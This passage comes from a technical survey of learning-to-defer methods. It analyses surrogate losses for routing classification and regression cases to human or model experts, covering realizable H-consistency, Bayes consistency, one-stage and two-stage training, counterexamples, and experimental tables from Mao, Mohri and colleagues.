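The proof of realizable H-consistency has two steps. The first shows that the error rate is at most the average loss divided by $\log 1.5\approx0.41$. If the expert is right but the system is wrong, some wrong class has an output at least as large as both $p_y$ and $p_\bot$, so $p_y + p_\bot$ is at most 2/3 and the loss is at least $\log 1.5$. If both are wrong, the loss is at least $\log 2$. The second step multiplies the scores of a perfect system by a growing constant, which sends its loss to zero. This requires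 a model class that is closed under scaling, meaning that it contains every multiple of each of its members. Linear functions and many neural networks satisfy this condition.

Training may not find the minimum that a guarantee describes. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear classifier and linear rejector with an error rate clearly below one half, even when a perfect pair exists. The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The system then outputs "yes" only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier outputs "yes", so learning the pair amounts to learning the intersection of two half-spaces, which was already known to be hard. They conclude that no convex surrogate can be guaranteed to work in this setting. Their own loss is not convex, but gradient descent reached zero training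 error on their synthetic linear data.

The table gives system accuracy in percent from their experiments. The experiments on synthetic data use linear models. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the expert is always correct on five of the ten classes and guesses on the rest.

| Data | Softmax | One-vs-all | Madras and others | Mozannar and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect system exists | 89.1 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
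| Synthetic, no perfect system | 82.8 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 78.5 | 78.6 | 55.0 | 79.5 |

The 2018 loss did best when a perfect system existed and worst in the other two settings. This is consistent with its guarantees, though the loss may also be harder to optimise. For the last column, Mozannar and colleagues mixed their loss with the classifier's ordinary cross-entropy and tuned the weight on validation data, and the mixed loss no longer has the guarantee.

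### Can one loss have both properties?

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was Bayes consistent, and left open whether any loss could be both Bayes consistent and realizable H-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) answered yes to both questions, but only the claim that such a loss exists holds up.

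They first rewrite the deferral loss for one expert. With $f(x)$ again the highest-scoring option and $c$ the expert's cost, it equals

$$c\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]+(1-c)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y\text{ and }f(x)\neq\bot].$$

Replacing the two indicators with a decreasing function $\Psi$ of the softmax outputs gives the family

$$c\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_\bot).$$

With error costs and $\Psi(u)=-\log u$, this loss is $L_{\text{RS}}$. Mao and colleagues also consider $\Psi(u)=(1-u^q)/q$ with $q$ between 0 and 1, and $\Psi(u)=1-u$. All three forms of $\Psi$ give losses that are realizable H-consistent if the model class is closed under scaling.

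For error costs, they also state an H-consistency bound of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ for the logarithmic version, which would make it Bayes consistent. A two-class example contradicts this. Suppose class 1 has probability 0.6 at some input, class 2 has 0.4, and the expert always answers class 1 there. The expected loss is

$$-0.6\log(p_1+p_\bot)-0.4\log p_2.$$

The surrogate is lowest when $p_2=0.4$ and $p_1+p_\bot=0.6$, however the 0.6 is divided. If it is divided equally, $p_1$ and $p_\bot$ are both 0.3, so the system predicts class 2. The system is wrong 60% of the time even though the surrogate is at its minimum and an error rate of 40% is possible. The versions with $q<1$ fail in the same way when the class probabilities are closer. For example, with $q=0.7$ and class probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46, an equal split gives outputs of 0.315, 0.37 and 0.315.

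A better way of breaking ties would not fix the logarithmic version. With one expert, it is the mixture loss of Hemmer and colleagues written with a single softmax. Only the decision rule differs, since it compares the expert's weight with that of the best class instead of the classifier's total weight. Suppose the class probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4, but the expert is right 65% of the time whichever label is true. The loss then has a single minimum, with outputs of 0.45 and 0.26 for the classes and 0.29 for the expert. Because 0.45 is greater than 0.29, the system keeps a case that it should defer.

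The version with $\Psi(u)=1-u$ avoids these failures. Mao and colleagues prove a linear bound of $(K+1)\epsilon$ for it, which holds for any costs between 0 and 1. This settles the open question of whether one loss can be both realizable H-consistent and Bayes consistent, since this version is both.

An H-consistency bound is not enough for this. The additive softmax loss has one but misses the perfect system in the three-position example because its minimizability gap is not zero. Mao and colleagues show that in ordinary classification, the gap vanishes for losses of this kind when a perfect model exists and the class is closed under scaling. In deferral, the softmax loss may still be positive for a perfect system. In the example, its lowest average would be 1.11 if each position could have its own scores, but no set of straight lines comes arbitrarily close to that, and the resulting gap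 allows mistakes at the minimum.

Mao and colleagues (2024) found little difference in accuracy on real data. On CIFAR-10H, which has human labels for CIFAR-10 images, accuracy over three runs was 96.6% for the new loss with $\Psi(u)=1-u$, 96.8% for the new loss with $q=0.7$, and 96.3% for both the softmax and one-vs-all losses, with standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. The classifier handled about 77% of the cases itself under the new losses, compared with 64% to 68% under the other two.

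### The family for several experts

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the rewriting to $J$ experts:

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j+1-J\Big)\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y\text{ and }f(x)\neq\bot_j]$$

A correct prediction makes every term zero. For a wrong class, all the indicators are 1 and the costs cancel, leaving 1. For deferral to expert $k$, only that expert's indicator drops out of the second sum, which leaves $c_k$. Replacing the indicators as before gives the new family:

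$$L_\Psi=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j+1-J\Big)\Psi(p_y)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\Psi(p_y+p_{\bot,j})$$

If costs are errors and $n$ experts are right, the first coefficient is $1-n$. It is negative when two or more experts are right, so the first term then decreases as the output on the true class, $p_y$, falls. With the logarithm, if two experts are right and have outputs close to one half each, the loss falls towards minus infinity as $p_y$ approaches zero. Mao and colleagues therefore require $\Psi(0)=1$ as well as $\Psi(1)=0$, which excludes the logarithm but allows $\Psi(u)=1-u^q$ for positive $q$.

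They state that every loss meeting these conditions is realizable H-consistent, but their proof shows only that a perfect system brings the surrogate to zero or below. For $q<1$, the minimum can be negative. With $q=0.7$ and two correct experts, each assigned probability one half, the loss is −0.23, and training the network to get closer to that value may cause mistakes elsewhere.

This happens in a variant of the three-position example where the two classes are equally likely everywhere, so only the experts can be reliably right.

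| Position | Share of cases | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| $x=-1$ | 1% | expert 2 only |
| $x=0$ | 1% | expert 1 only |
| $x=1$ | 98% | both experts |

In a perfect system, expert 1's lead over expert 2 is negative at $x=-1$ and positive at $x=0$, so it is even larger at $x=1$. But the loss at $x=1$ is lowest when the experts tie. The best perfect system has an average loss of −0.2189. A system with a tie at $x=1$ and expert 2 ahead at $x=-1$ and $x=0$ has a lower average loss, −0.2197, but is wrong at $x=0$.

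The problem disappears if at most one expert is right on each case, because the first coefficient is then never negative. The following guarantees for error costs take these examples into account.

| $\Psi(u)$ | One expert | Several experts |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log u$ | Realizable H-consistent, not Bayes consistent | Excluded, since the loss can be unbounded below |
| $1-u^q$, with $0<q<1$ | Realizable H-consistent, not Bayes consistent | Realizable H-consistent if at most one expert is right per case, not Bayes consistent |
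| $1-u$ | Both | Both |

### Why the linear version has both guarantees

With $\Psi(u)=1-u$ and error costs, most of the formula cancels:

$$L_{\text{lin}}=1-\pi,\qquad \pi=p_y+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\,p_{\bot,j}$$

Here $\pi$ is the total softmax output of the true class and all correct experts. If the system chose an option at random according to its softmax outputs, it would be wrong with probability $1-\pi$.

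This makes both guarantees easy to prove. If the system is wrong on a case, its chosen option has an output of at least $1/(K+J)$, so the loss on that case is at least that large. The error rate is therefore at most $K+J$ times the average loss, and scaling up a perfect system sends both the loss and the error rate to zero.

For Bayes consistency, let $v_i$ again be the value of option $i$, which is $\eta_k$ for a class and $\alpha_j$ for an expert. The expected loss at one input is $1-\sum_i v_ip_i$, and its excess over the minimum is

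$$\sum_i p_i\,(v_{\max}-v_i).$$

The chosen option alone contributes at least $1/(K+J)$ of its regret to this sum, so its regret is at most $(K+J)\epsilon$. Mao and colleagues prove this bound for general costs, with minimizability gaps for restricted classes.

The 2023 family already contained an equivalent loss. With mean absolute error as the base loss, its formula is

$$1-p_y+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)(1-p_{\bot,j}).$$

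This loss exceeds the 2025 loss by $\sum_j(1-c_j)$, which does not depend on the scores, so the two losses have the same gradients and minimisers. Mao and colleagues list the 2023 family as lacking realizable H-consistency, which is true of its cross-entropy version but not of this version.

### Experiments with two specialists

Mao and colleagues tested the linear version on four image datasets, with error costs and five runs each. Expert 1 was always right on the first 30% of the classes and always wrong on the others. Expert 2 was always right on the next 30% and always wrong on the others. The baselines were a loss from Verma and colleagues and one from the 2023 family, both in logistic form. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the share of images that the classifier kept.

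| Data | Verma and others | 2023 family | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.85 (62.9 kept) | 91.98 (66.6 kept) | 92.21 (38.8 kept) |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.13 (39.8 kept) | 64.93 (49.2 kept) | 65.39 (34.4 kept) |
| SVHN | 95.91 (64.7 kept) | 95.78 (78.9 kept) | 96.08 (27.1 kept) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.61 (47.0 kept) | 50.89 (45.6 kept) | 51.13 (21.7 kept) |

The accuracies are close, and Mao and colleagues claim only that their loss matches the baselines on such data. The deferral rates differ much more. On CIFAR-10, the linear version sent 30.5% of the images to expert 1 and 30.8% to expert 2, almost exactly the shares that those experts always classify correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, it sent 45.7% to expert 2, whose classes make up only 30% of the images. At least 15.7% of all images therefore went to an expert certain to misclassify them.

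In a further experiment where a perfect linear system existed, both the linear version and the one with $q=0.7$ came close to 100% accuracy, while the two baselines did not. None of these experiments tested the situation in which $q<1$ can fail, because at most one expert was right on any case.

### The cost of a loss that only counts the total

The slope of the linear version with respect to a score $g_i$ follows from the derivative of the softmax. With $t_i$ equal to 1 for the true class and the correct experts and 0 for the other options,

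$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{lin}}}{\partial g_i}=p_i\,(\pi-t_i).$$

The slope is $-p_i(1-\pi)$ for a correct option and $p_i\pi$ for a wrong one. The absolute slopes add up to $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which is close to zero when $\pi$ is small. If a network puts only 1% of its output on correct options, the total is about 0.02, whereas it would be 1.98 with $-\log\pi$ as the loss.

This affects the classifier most when the experts are wrong, which is when the classifier is needed. Suppose an untrained network gives equal outputs for ten classes and two experts. If both experts are right, $\pi$ is 0.25 and the total slope is 0.375. If neither is right, only the true class counts toward $\pi$, and the total slope falls to 0.153.

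The slope is also steeper for whichever correct option already has the larger output. If the true class has an output of 0.05 and a correct expert has 0.40, their slopes are −0.0275 and −0.22, so gradient descent initially raises the expert's score eight times as fast. This could explain why the classifier learned so little with this loss in Montreuil and colleagues' tests.

On a single case, the loss is the same however the output is divided among the correct options. For example, an output of 0.9 on the true class gives the same loss as 0.9 on a correct expert or 0.45 on each. The additive softmax loss, by contrast, is lowest when all correct options have equal outputs.

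Averaging over cases restores the ranking needed for the decision. The average slope at one input is

$$p_i\,(\bar v-v_i),\qquad \bar v=\sum_{i'}p_{i'}v_{i'}.$$

Gradient descent raises the score of every option that is more accurate than the current weighted average. In the running example, the accuracies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the classes and 0.7 and 0.5 for the experts. When the outputs are equal, the average is 0.44 and expert 1's score rises fastest. The loss approaches its minimum of 0.3 as expert 1's output approaches 1, so the system defers to the right expert.

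From another starting point, the ranking may get worse before it improves. If class 1 has an output of 0.8, expert 1 has 0.1, and the other options split the rest equally, the weighted average is 0.58. The slopes are −0.016 for class 1 and −0.012 for expert 1, so class 1's lead grows at first, even though expert 1 is more accurate. The lead starts to shrink only as the average rises towards 0.6.

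The outputs still do not estimate the experts' accuracies. If expert 1 is better than every other option, its output approaches 1 at the minimum and every other output approaches zero, whether expert 1 is right 70% or 99% of the time. Before training reaches the minimum, the outputs depend partly on where it started. If expert 1 later starts charging a fee, the developer has no estimated accuracy to subtract it from and would have to retrain the system or fit a separate model of each expert's accuracy.

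## How is deferral learned when the classifier is already trained?

If the classifier already exists, the developer can freeze it and train only a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the $J$ experts. This two-stage method has guarantees similar to those for joint training, but the classifier can't adapt to what the experts are good at.

Joint training requires retraining the classifier, which can be too expensive. Mao, Mohri and colleagues point out in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) that retraining a large language model could take weeks or months. They suggest that a system with such a model can send uncertain cases to a larger, more accurate model to reduce made-up answers, or send suitable cases to smaller models distilled from the original to save computing time.

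Earlier two-phase methods did not start from a classifier already trained with an ordinary loss. Okati and colleagues (2021) alternated between training the classifier on cases where it beat the human expert and refitting the rejector. Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) corrected the output of a jointly trained system.

### The two-stage method

In the first stage, the developer trains the class scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$ with a standard loss such as cross-entropy. This training needs only inputs and labels, not the experts' answers. The classifier $h(x)$ predicts the class with the highest score, and the scores stay fixed after this stage.

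In the second stage, the classifier becomes option 0. Its score is the frozen top class score, $g_0(x)=\max_k g_k(x)$. The developer trains one score $g_{\bot,j}$ for each expert by minimising

$$L_h=-\mathbb{1}[h(x)=y]\,\log p_0(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j(x,y))\,\log p_{\bot,j}(x),$$

where $p$ is a softmax over the $J+1$ options. The system defers if some expert's score is higher than the top class score, exactly as in the one-stage systems.

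The loss $L_h$ is derived by rewriting the deferral loss as before. Once the classifier is fixed, each of the $J+1$ options has a known cost on each training case, and the classifier's cost is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The deferral loss is then a constant plus a weighted sum of classification errors, where the weight for each option is one minus that option's cost. Replacing the errors with cross-entropy gives $L_h$, and other multi-class losses can be used instead of cross-entropy.

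Suppose the classifier is right with probability 0.6 at some input. Expert 1 is right 70% of the time and costs 0.2 when right and 1 when wrong, which is 0.8 for an error plus a fee of 0.2. Expert 2 is right half the time and charges no fee. The expected weights are

$$0.60,\qquad 1-(0.8\times0.3+0.2)=0.56,\qquad 0.50.$$

At the minimum, the softmax outputs are proportional to these weights, so they are 0.361, 0.337 and 0.301, and the case stays with the classifier. Without the fee, expert 1's weight would be 0.76 and the case would go to expert 1.

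These outputs contain less information than those of the additive softmax loss. Weights of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 would give the same three outputs, so the outputs show only how the options compare. To estimate an expert's accuracy, the developer also needs a calibrated estimate of how often the classifier is right.

### The version with a separate rejector

Mao and colleagues also give a version in which the rejector has its own functions $r_1,\dots,r_J$. The classifier keeps the case if all of them are positive. Otherwise the case goes to the expert with the smallest value. The loss is $L_h$ with the score of option 0 set to zero and the score of expert $j$ set to $-r_j(x)$. In the example, the best values are $r_1=0.07$ and $r_2=0.18$, so the classifier again keeps the case.

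Separate rejectors were a problem for joint training, because with three or more classes the natural surrogates put the rejector's border in the wrong place. That problem disappears here. With one expert and a constant cost $c$, the best rejector is

$$r(x)=\log\frac{\alpha_0(x)}{1-c},$$

where $\alpha_0(x)$ is the probability that the frozen classifier is right. This is zero exactly when $\alpha_0(x)=1-c$, however the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

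The separate rejector may also be easier to learn. In the score-based version, the experts' scores must change with the classifier's top score from one input to the next. If the top score is 1 on one image and 12 on another, and the example's weights apply to both, expert 1's score must be 0.93 on the first and 11.93 on the second, while the separate rejector's value is 0.07 on both.

### A bound with one term for each stage

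Let $\epsilon_1$ be the first-stage surrogate's excess plus its minimizability gap, and let $\epsilon_2$ be the same sum for $L_h$. If both stages use losses with H-consistency bounds, Mao and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{def}}+\mathcal{M}_{\text{def}}\;\le\;\Gamma_1(\epsilon_1)+\Big(J+1-\sum_j\underline{c}_j\Big)\,\Gamma_2\!\left(\frac{\epsilon_2}{J-\sum_j\overline{c}_j}\right),$$

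where each cost $c_j$ lies between $\underline{c}_j$ and $\overline{c}_j$. With cross-entropy in both stages, $\Gamma_1(t)=\Gamma_2(t)=\sqrt{2t}$. If $\Gamma_2$ is linear, the two factors that contain $J$ drop out.

The proof splits the system's regret at one input into two parts. The first is the loss from choosing poorly among the $J+1$ options, given the classifier as it is. The second is the extra loss that remains even with the best choice, because the classifier is worse than it could be.

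The second part is never larger than the classifier's own regret, and it can be much smaller. Suppose the frozen classifier in the example had predicted class 2, which is right only 30% of the time. Its error would be 0.7 instead of 0.4, a regret of 0.3. But the rejector could then send the case to expert 1 at an expected cost of 0.44, so the system's regret would be only 0.04, although the bound still allows for 0.3.

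The printed bound has a more serious weakness. If every expert can cost as much as 1, which is true whenever the cost is simply the expert's error, then $\sum_j\overline{c}_j=J$ and the divisor is zero. The bound then says nothing. The proof supports a better result, for the same reason as in the one-stage case. At each input, the regret from a poor choice is at most $S\,\Gamma_2(\cdot/S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the expected weights, and this expression never decreases as $S$ grows. Using the largest possible $S$ in both places gives, for error costs and cross-entropy,

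$$\sqrt{2\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{2(J+1)\,\epsilon_2}.$$

The direct calculation for the additive softmax loss also applies here and replaces the second term with $2\sqrt{\epsilon_2}$, which does not depend on $J$. If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are both 0.01, the excess deferral loss is at most 0.14 + 0.20 = 0.34 for any number of experts.

### Why the frozen score needed a new proof

The theorem requires an H-consistency bound for a loss in which one score is fixed, and no such bound existed. Earlier proofs compare the trained scoring function with a second one, obtained by changing the scores of two options in the most favourable way. This works only if both scores can take any value. If one of the two options is the frozen classifier, its score is fixed, and a most favourable change may not exist.

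The new proof changes the softmax outputs instead of the scores. It moves some of the output between the option the system chose and the best option, and leaves the other outputs unchanged. The classifier's output can change even though its score is frozen, because the experts' scores appear in the softmax denominator. In the example, where the frozen score is 1, raising both experts' scores by 1 lowers the classifier's output from 0.36 to 0.17.

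The resulting bounds have the same form as before, but the second stage has only $J+1$ options instead of $K+J$. The mean absolute error has a linear bound, so its constant is $J+1$. With a thousand classes and three experts, the constant is 4 instead of the one-stage version's 1,003. The number of classes affects only the first-stage term.

### Why realizable consistency covers only constant costs

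Mao and colleagues state that their losses are realizable H-consistent when each expert has a constant cost $\beta_j$, whether the expert is right or wrong. This setting is closer to abstention, which has a fixed penalty, than to deferral.

Constant costs make the problem much easier, because a perfect system never needs to divide the cases between the classifier and the experts. If it ever defers to expert $j$, then $\beta_j$ must be zero, so sending every case to that expert is also perfect. If it never defers, the classifier is perfect on its own.

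With error costs, freezing the classifier can make a perfect system unreachable. The earlier example with three positions, where the expert is right only at $x=1$, shows this. A linear classifier trained alone with cross-entropy predicts class 1 everywhere. Both the classifier and the expert are wrong at $x=0$, so no rejector can correct the mistake, and the system is wrong on at least 10% of cases.

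A perfect system must defer $x=1$ to the expert and use a classifier that predicts class 2 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$. Alone, this classifier would be wrong on 80% of cases, so training a classifier without considering the expert would not produce it.

The result fails for the score-based version even when costs are constant. The printed proof multiplies a perfect system's scores by a growing constant and wrongly treats the loss terms of the other options as going to zero, when $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero.

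A counterexample needs only four equally common inputs, $x=-3,-1,1,3$, where the positive inputs belong to class 1 and the negative ones to class 2. The class scores $5x$ and $-5x$ classify every input correctly, so never deferring has zero loss. Suppose deferring to the only expert gives a loss of 0.1 on every input, and the expert's score must be a linear function of $x$. The frozen top class scores are 15, 5, 5 and 15. The surrogate loss would be lowest if the expert's score were slightly below the top class score at every input, but no straight line achieves this. The best line is flat at about 7.9, which is above 5, so the system defers at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ and has a loss of 0.1 on half of the inputs. Larger class scores lead to the same mistake. The separate rejector avoids it here because the best value of $r$ is the same small positive constant at every input.

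### The 2023 experiments

Mao and colleagues tested the score-based version on SVHN and CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy in both stages. The classifier and the deferral model were again ResNet-4 networks, and the experts were the same sizes as in the one-stage experiments. The table gives the system's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Data and cost | Classifier alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
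|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, errors only | 91.12 | 91.85 | 92.77 | 93.30 |
| CIFAR-10, errors only | 70.56 | 72.63 | 75.84 | 77.68 |
| SVHN, errors plus a fee | 91.12 | 91.66 | 92.05 | 92.19 |
| CIFAR-10, errors plus a fee | 70.56 | 71.73 | 72.31 | 72.42 |

Accuracy rose with each added expert, but each new expert was also a larger network. The paper does not give the experts' own accuracies, so the results cannot show whether choosing an expert for each input was better than sending every input to the largest network.

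The fees were also the same as in the one-stage runs. With one expert on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 1.17 percentage points. If each error adds a loss of 1, a fee of 0.30 per deferral outweighs this gain when the system defers more than 3.9% of cases. Mao and colleagues do not report how often it deferred.

The theory again does not cover the runs with fees if an error still cost 1, and with cross-entropy the loss could then decrease without limit. The description of the experiments does not mention rescaling the costs.

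### The 2025 loss for a classifier and one expert

In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao and colleagues aim to extend realizable H-consistency to error costs in the second stage. "Realizable" has a narrower meaning here because it requires a perfect rejector for the already trained classifier, so this form of consistency does not help in the three-position example above.

Their method treats the frozen classifier as just another expert and trains a score for every option, including the classifier's. Let $c_0=\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]$ be the classifier's cost. With one expert, the loss is

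$$c_0\,\Phi(g_{\bot,1}-g_0)+c_1\,\Phi(g_0-g_{\bot,1}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a decreasing function such as $\log(1+e^{-t})$. If the classifier is wrong, the first term raises the expert's score relative to the classifier's. If the expert is wrong, the second term does the opposite.

The 2023 loss weights each option by one minus its cost, whereas the 2025 loss weights it by the other option's cost. The two losses differ when both options are right or both are wrong. If both are right, the 2025 loss is zero for any scores, but the 2023 loss is lowest when the scores tie, although either choice would be correct.

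This matters when the rejector is limited. Suppose only the classifier is right at $x=-1$ (1% of cases), only the expert is right at $x=0$ (another 1%), and both are right at $x=1$ (the remaining 98%). A linear rejector that defers whenever $x>-0.5$ makes no mistakes. But minimizing the 2023 loss, in its separate-rejector form, brings the difference between the scores almost to zero at $x=1$. A straight line that is close to zero there has the same sign at $x=-1$ and $x=0$, so the system must be wrong at one of them. At the minimum, it is wrong at $x=0$, where it doesn't defer to the expert. The cases at $x=1$ add nothing to the 2025 loss, which approaches zero as the scores of a perfect rejector grow.

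The 2025 loss also has an H-consistency bound. With the logistic $\Phi$, the bound is a square root, and with the hinge loss $\max(0,1-t)$ it is linear. The hinge loss caused trouble in the one-vs-all setting because several options could end up with the same score. Here the decision depends only on the sign of one difference, and the hinge loss gets that right. (The printed constants again divide by a sum of lower cost limits, which is zero for error costs, but they drop out of the linear bound.)

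### The 2025 loss for more experts

For $J$ experts and the classifier, the loss becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{J}\Big(\sum_{i'\neq i}c_{i'}-J+1\Big)\Psi(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax output of option $i$ and $\Psi$ is a decreasing function such as $-\log u$ or $1-u$. With $J=1$ and the logarithm, this is the loss for one expert with the logistic $\Phi$.

If $n$ options are correct on a case, counting the classifier, then with error costs each correct option has weight $2-n$ and each wrong option has weight $1-n$. When two of three options are correct, the correct ones have weight 0 and the wrong one has weight −1. With the logarithm, the loss then decreases without bound as the wrong option's output approaches zero.

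Mao and colleagues therefore assume that at most one option is right on each case. This rules out most uses of deferral, although they call their assumptions natural. For example, if the classifier and one expert are each right on 90% of cases, they are both right on at least 80%.

The assumption also makes the two losses the same in the setting where the new guarantee applies. A perfect rejector can exist only if every case has at least one right option. The assumption allows at most one, so exactly one option is right, and it has weight 1 while the others have weight 0. The 2023 loss has the same weights, so its separate-rejector version has the same guarantee under the same assumption. For error costs, the new loss therefore extends realizable H-consistency only when there is a single expert.

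The H-consistency bound for the new loss requires non-negative weights. For error costs and two or more experts, this is the same assumption as before. Under this assumption, the logarithmic version has a bound of $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which matches the direct calculation above and does not grow with $J$.

The two-stage experiments compared the two losses on data where exactly one of three simulated experts was right on each image. The experts covered 30%, 30% and 40% of the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent over five runs, with standard deviations.

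| Data | 2023 loss | 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92 ± 0.14 | 93.34 ± 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99 ± 0.19 | 68.70 ± 0.23 |
| SVHN | 96.30 ± 0.06 | 96.47 ± 0.08 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81 ± 0.17 | 46.62 ± 0.24 |

Both losses used the logarithm, so their weights and formulas were identical on these data. The small but consistent lead of the 2025 loss must have another cause. The older method may have run with one score frozen, but the paper does not include this detail. On Tiny ImageNet, neither system did much better than sending every image to the third expert, which would be right on 40% of them.

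The 2025 paper also improves the bounds for problems in which the best option is usually well ahead of the others. Suppose the best option's expected cost is always at least $\gamma$ below that of any other option. For the cross-entropy losses, a regret of $\rho$ at some input requires a surrogate excess of at least $\rho^2/4$. Any mistake has a regret of at least $\gamma$, so the excess is at least $\gamma\rho/4$, and the average regret is at most $4\epsilon/\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, this limit is 0.004, compared with 0.02 from $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Mao and colleagues prove a general version, for one and two stages, in which small gaps may occur but must be rare, and the bound lies between the square-root and linear forms.

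*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes the 2025 results as, to its authors' knowledge, the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer. For two-stage systems with several experts, that generality depends on an assumption that good experts will usually violate. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) continues the work on frozen classifiers in the single-expert setting, and other papers extend the two-stage method to regression and to several tasks at once.

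### One stage or two?

Joint training is useful because the classifier can specialise in the cases where the experts are weak. This can make a large difference. In the three-position example, the best classifier for the team is wrong on 80% of cases by itself.

Experiments give some support to joint training, though none was designed to compare it with two-stage training. The closest comparison uses the one-stage experiments of Mao, Mohri and Zhong. Without fees, the one-stage systems were more accurate for every number of experts, by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on SVHN and by 0.7 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. But they used generalized cross-entropy instead of cross-entropy, so the number of stages may not explain the whole gap. With fees, the gap on CIFAR-10 reached 4 points, but accuracy is then a poor measure because deferring less also reduces the fees.

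Freezing the classifier keeps the deferral loss from changing it. Liu and colleagues saw classifier accuracy decline on ImageNet as they added experts, and the same decline occurred on CIFAR-100 and on MiceBone and Chaoyang, two datasets with answers from real experts. A frozen classifier has the same accuracy with twenty experts as with one. The rejector may still choose badly, but the developer can switch it off and go back to the original classifier.

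With two-stage training, the classifier can also learn from every labelled case, and only the rejector has to be trained on cases that the experts have answered. If an expert leaves or a new one joins, the developer retrains only the rejector.

If the second stage reuses the classifier's training data, the rejector may learn to defer too rarely, because a large network may classify nearly all of its training cases correctly even though it makes many mistakes on new ones. Suppose the classifier in the running example is right on 95% of the training cases that resemble the input, but on only 60% of new ones. If each expert's cost is the expert's error, the rejector would learn weights of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50 and keep cases that should go to expert 1. Training the rejector on held-out cases avoids this. An expert that is itself a model trained on the same data needs the same precaution.

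How much performance is lost by freezing the classifier depends mainly on the classifier's capacity. With unlimited capacity, the best classifier for the team is also the best one without experts, so specialising would gain nothing. A large pretrained model is probably closer to that situation than a ResNet-4, and it also takes the most compute to retrain. Joint training is more promising for a small classifier whose experts are reliable on a large and recognisable share of the cases.

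## Do the guarantees extend to regression, several tasks and several experts per case?

The guarantees extend to regression, to cases with two outputs and to cases that go to several experts. In each of these problems, every option still has a cost, and the goal is to find the options with the lowest expected cost. The guarantees do not extend to every reasonable-looking loss. For example, one natural loss for choosing both an expert and extra information for that expert is not Bayes consistent.

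### Regression

In regression, the label and the predictor's output $h(x)$ are numbers, such as house prices. The additive softmax and one-vs-all losses need a score for every possible label, but a continuous label has infinitely many values, so these losses cannot treat experts as extra classes. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) therefore uses a separate rejector, which scores the predictor (option 0) and each expert and selects the option with the highest score.

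Let $c_0$ be the predictor's loss on a case, such as its squared error, and $c_j$ the loss of expert $j$ plus any fee. The deferral loss is the value for the chosen option. These values must have an upper limit, but that limit need not be 1.

The two-stage classification loss gives each option a weight of one minus its cost. This fails if the predictor is still learning, because the loss would contain the term $-(1-c_0)\log p_0$, which falls as the predictor gets worse. Mao and colleagues instead weight each option by the total cost of all the others. With $T=\sum_{i=0}^{J}c_i$, the deferral loss equals

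$$\sum_{i=0}^{J}(T-c_i)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)\neq i]-(J-1)\,T.$$

If the system chooses option $a$, the sum is $JT-(T-c_a)$, and subtracting $(J-1)T$ leaves $c_a$. Replacing each indicator with a multi-class loss $\ell$ gives the single-stage loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_{i=0}^{J}(T-c_i)\,\ell(g,i)-(J-1)\,c_0$$

Training cannot change the experts' part of $(J-1)T$, so that part can be dropped, but the predictor's part has to stay. If the predictor is trained and frozen beforehand, its part can be dropped too, and the remaining sum is the two-stage loss.

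Collecting the terms that contain $c_0$ gives each case's weight in the predictor's training, $\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ell(g,j)-(J-1)$. Mao and colleagues require $\ell(g,i)$ to be at least 1 whenever option $i$ does not have the highest score, which holds for $-\log_2 p_i$. The weight is then at least 1 on cases the predictor keeps and never negative on the others.

With one expert, this makes the predictor specialise. A case's weight is 3.3 if the expert's softmax output is 0.1, but only 0.15 if it is 0.9. The effect is much weaker with two experts. If the output is 0.9 for the predictor and 0.05 for each expert, the weight is 7.6. If the outputs of the predictor and expert 1 are swapped, the weight is still 3.5, because the low output for expert 2 makes $\ell(g,2)$ large. The predictor therefore keeps learning from cases that it will almost certainly hand over.

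Let $M$ be the largest possible total cost. With the logistic loss and unrestricted functions, a single-stage surrogate excess of $\epsilon$ limits the excess deferral loss to

$$\sqrt{2JM\epsilon}.$$

The published bound is the larger of this and $\epsilon$, but $\epsilon$ is larger only when both exceed any loss the system could have. For restricted model classes, Mao and colleagues prove an H-consistency bound of the same form that includes minimizability gaps. For the two-stage method, the bound is $\epsilon_1+\sqrt{2JM\epsilon_2}$, where $\epsilon_1$ is the predictor's own excess loss. The $\epsilon_1$ term has no square root because the first stage can minimise the squared error directly.

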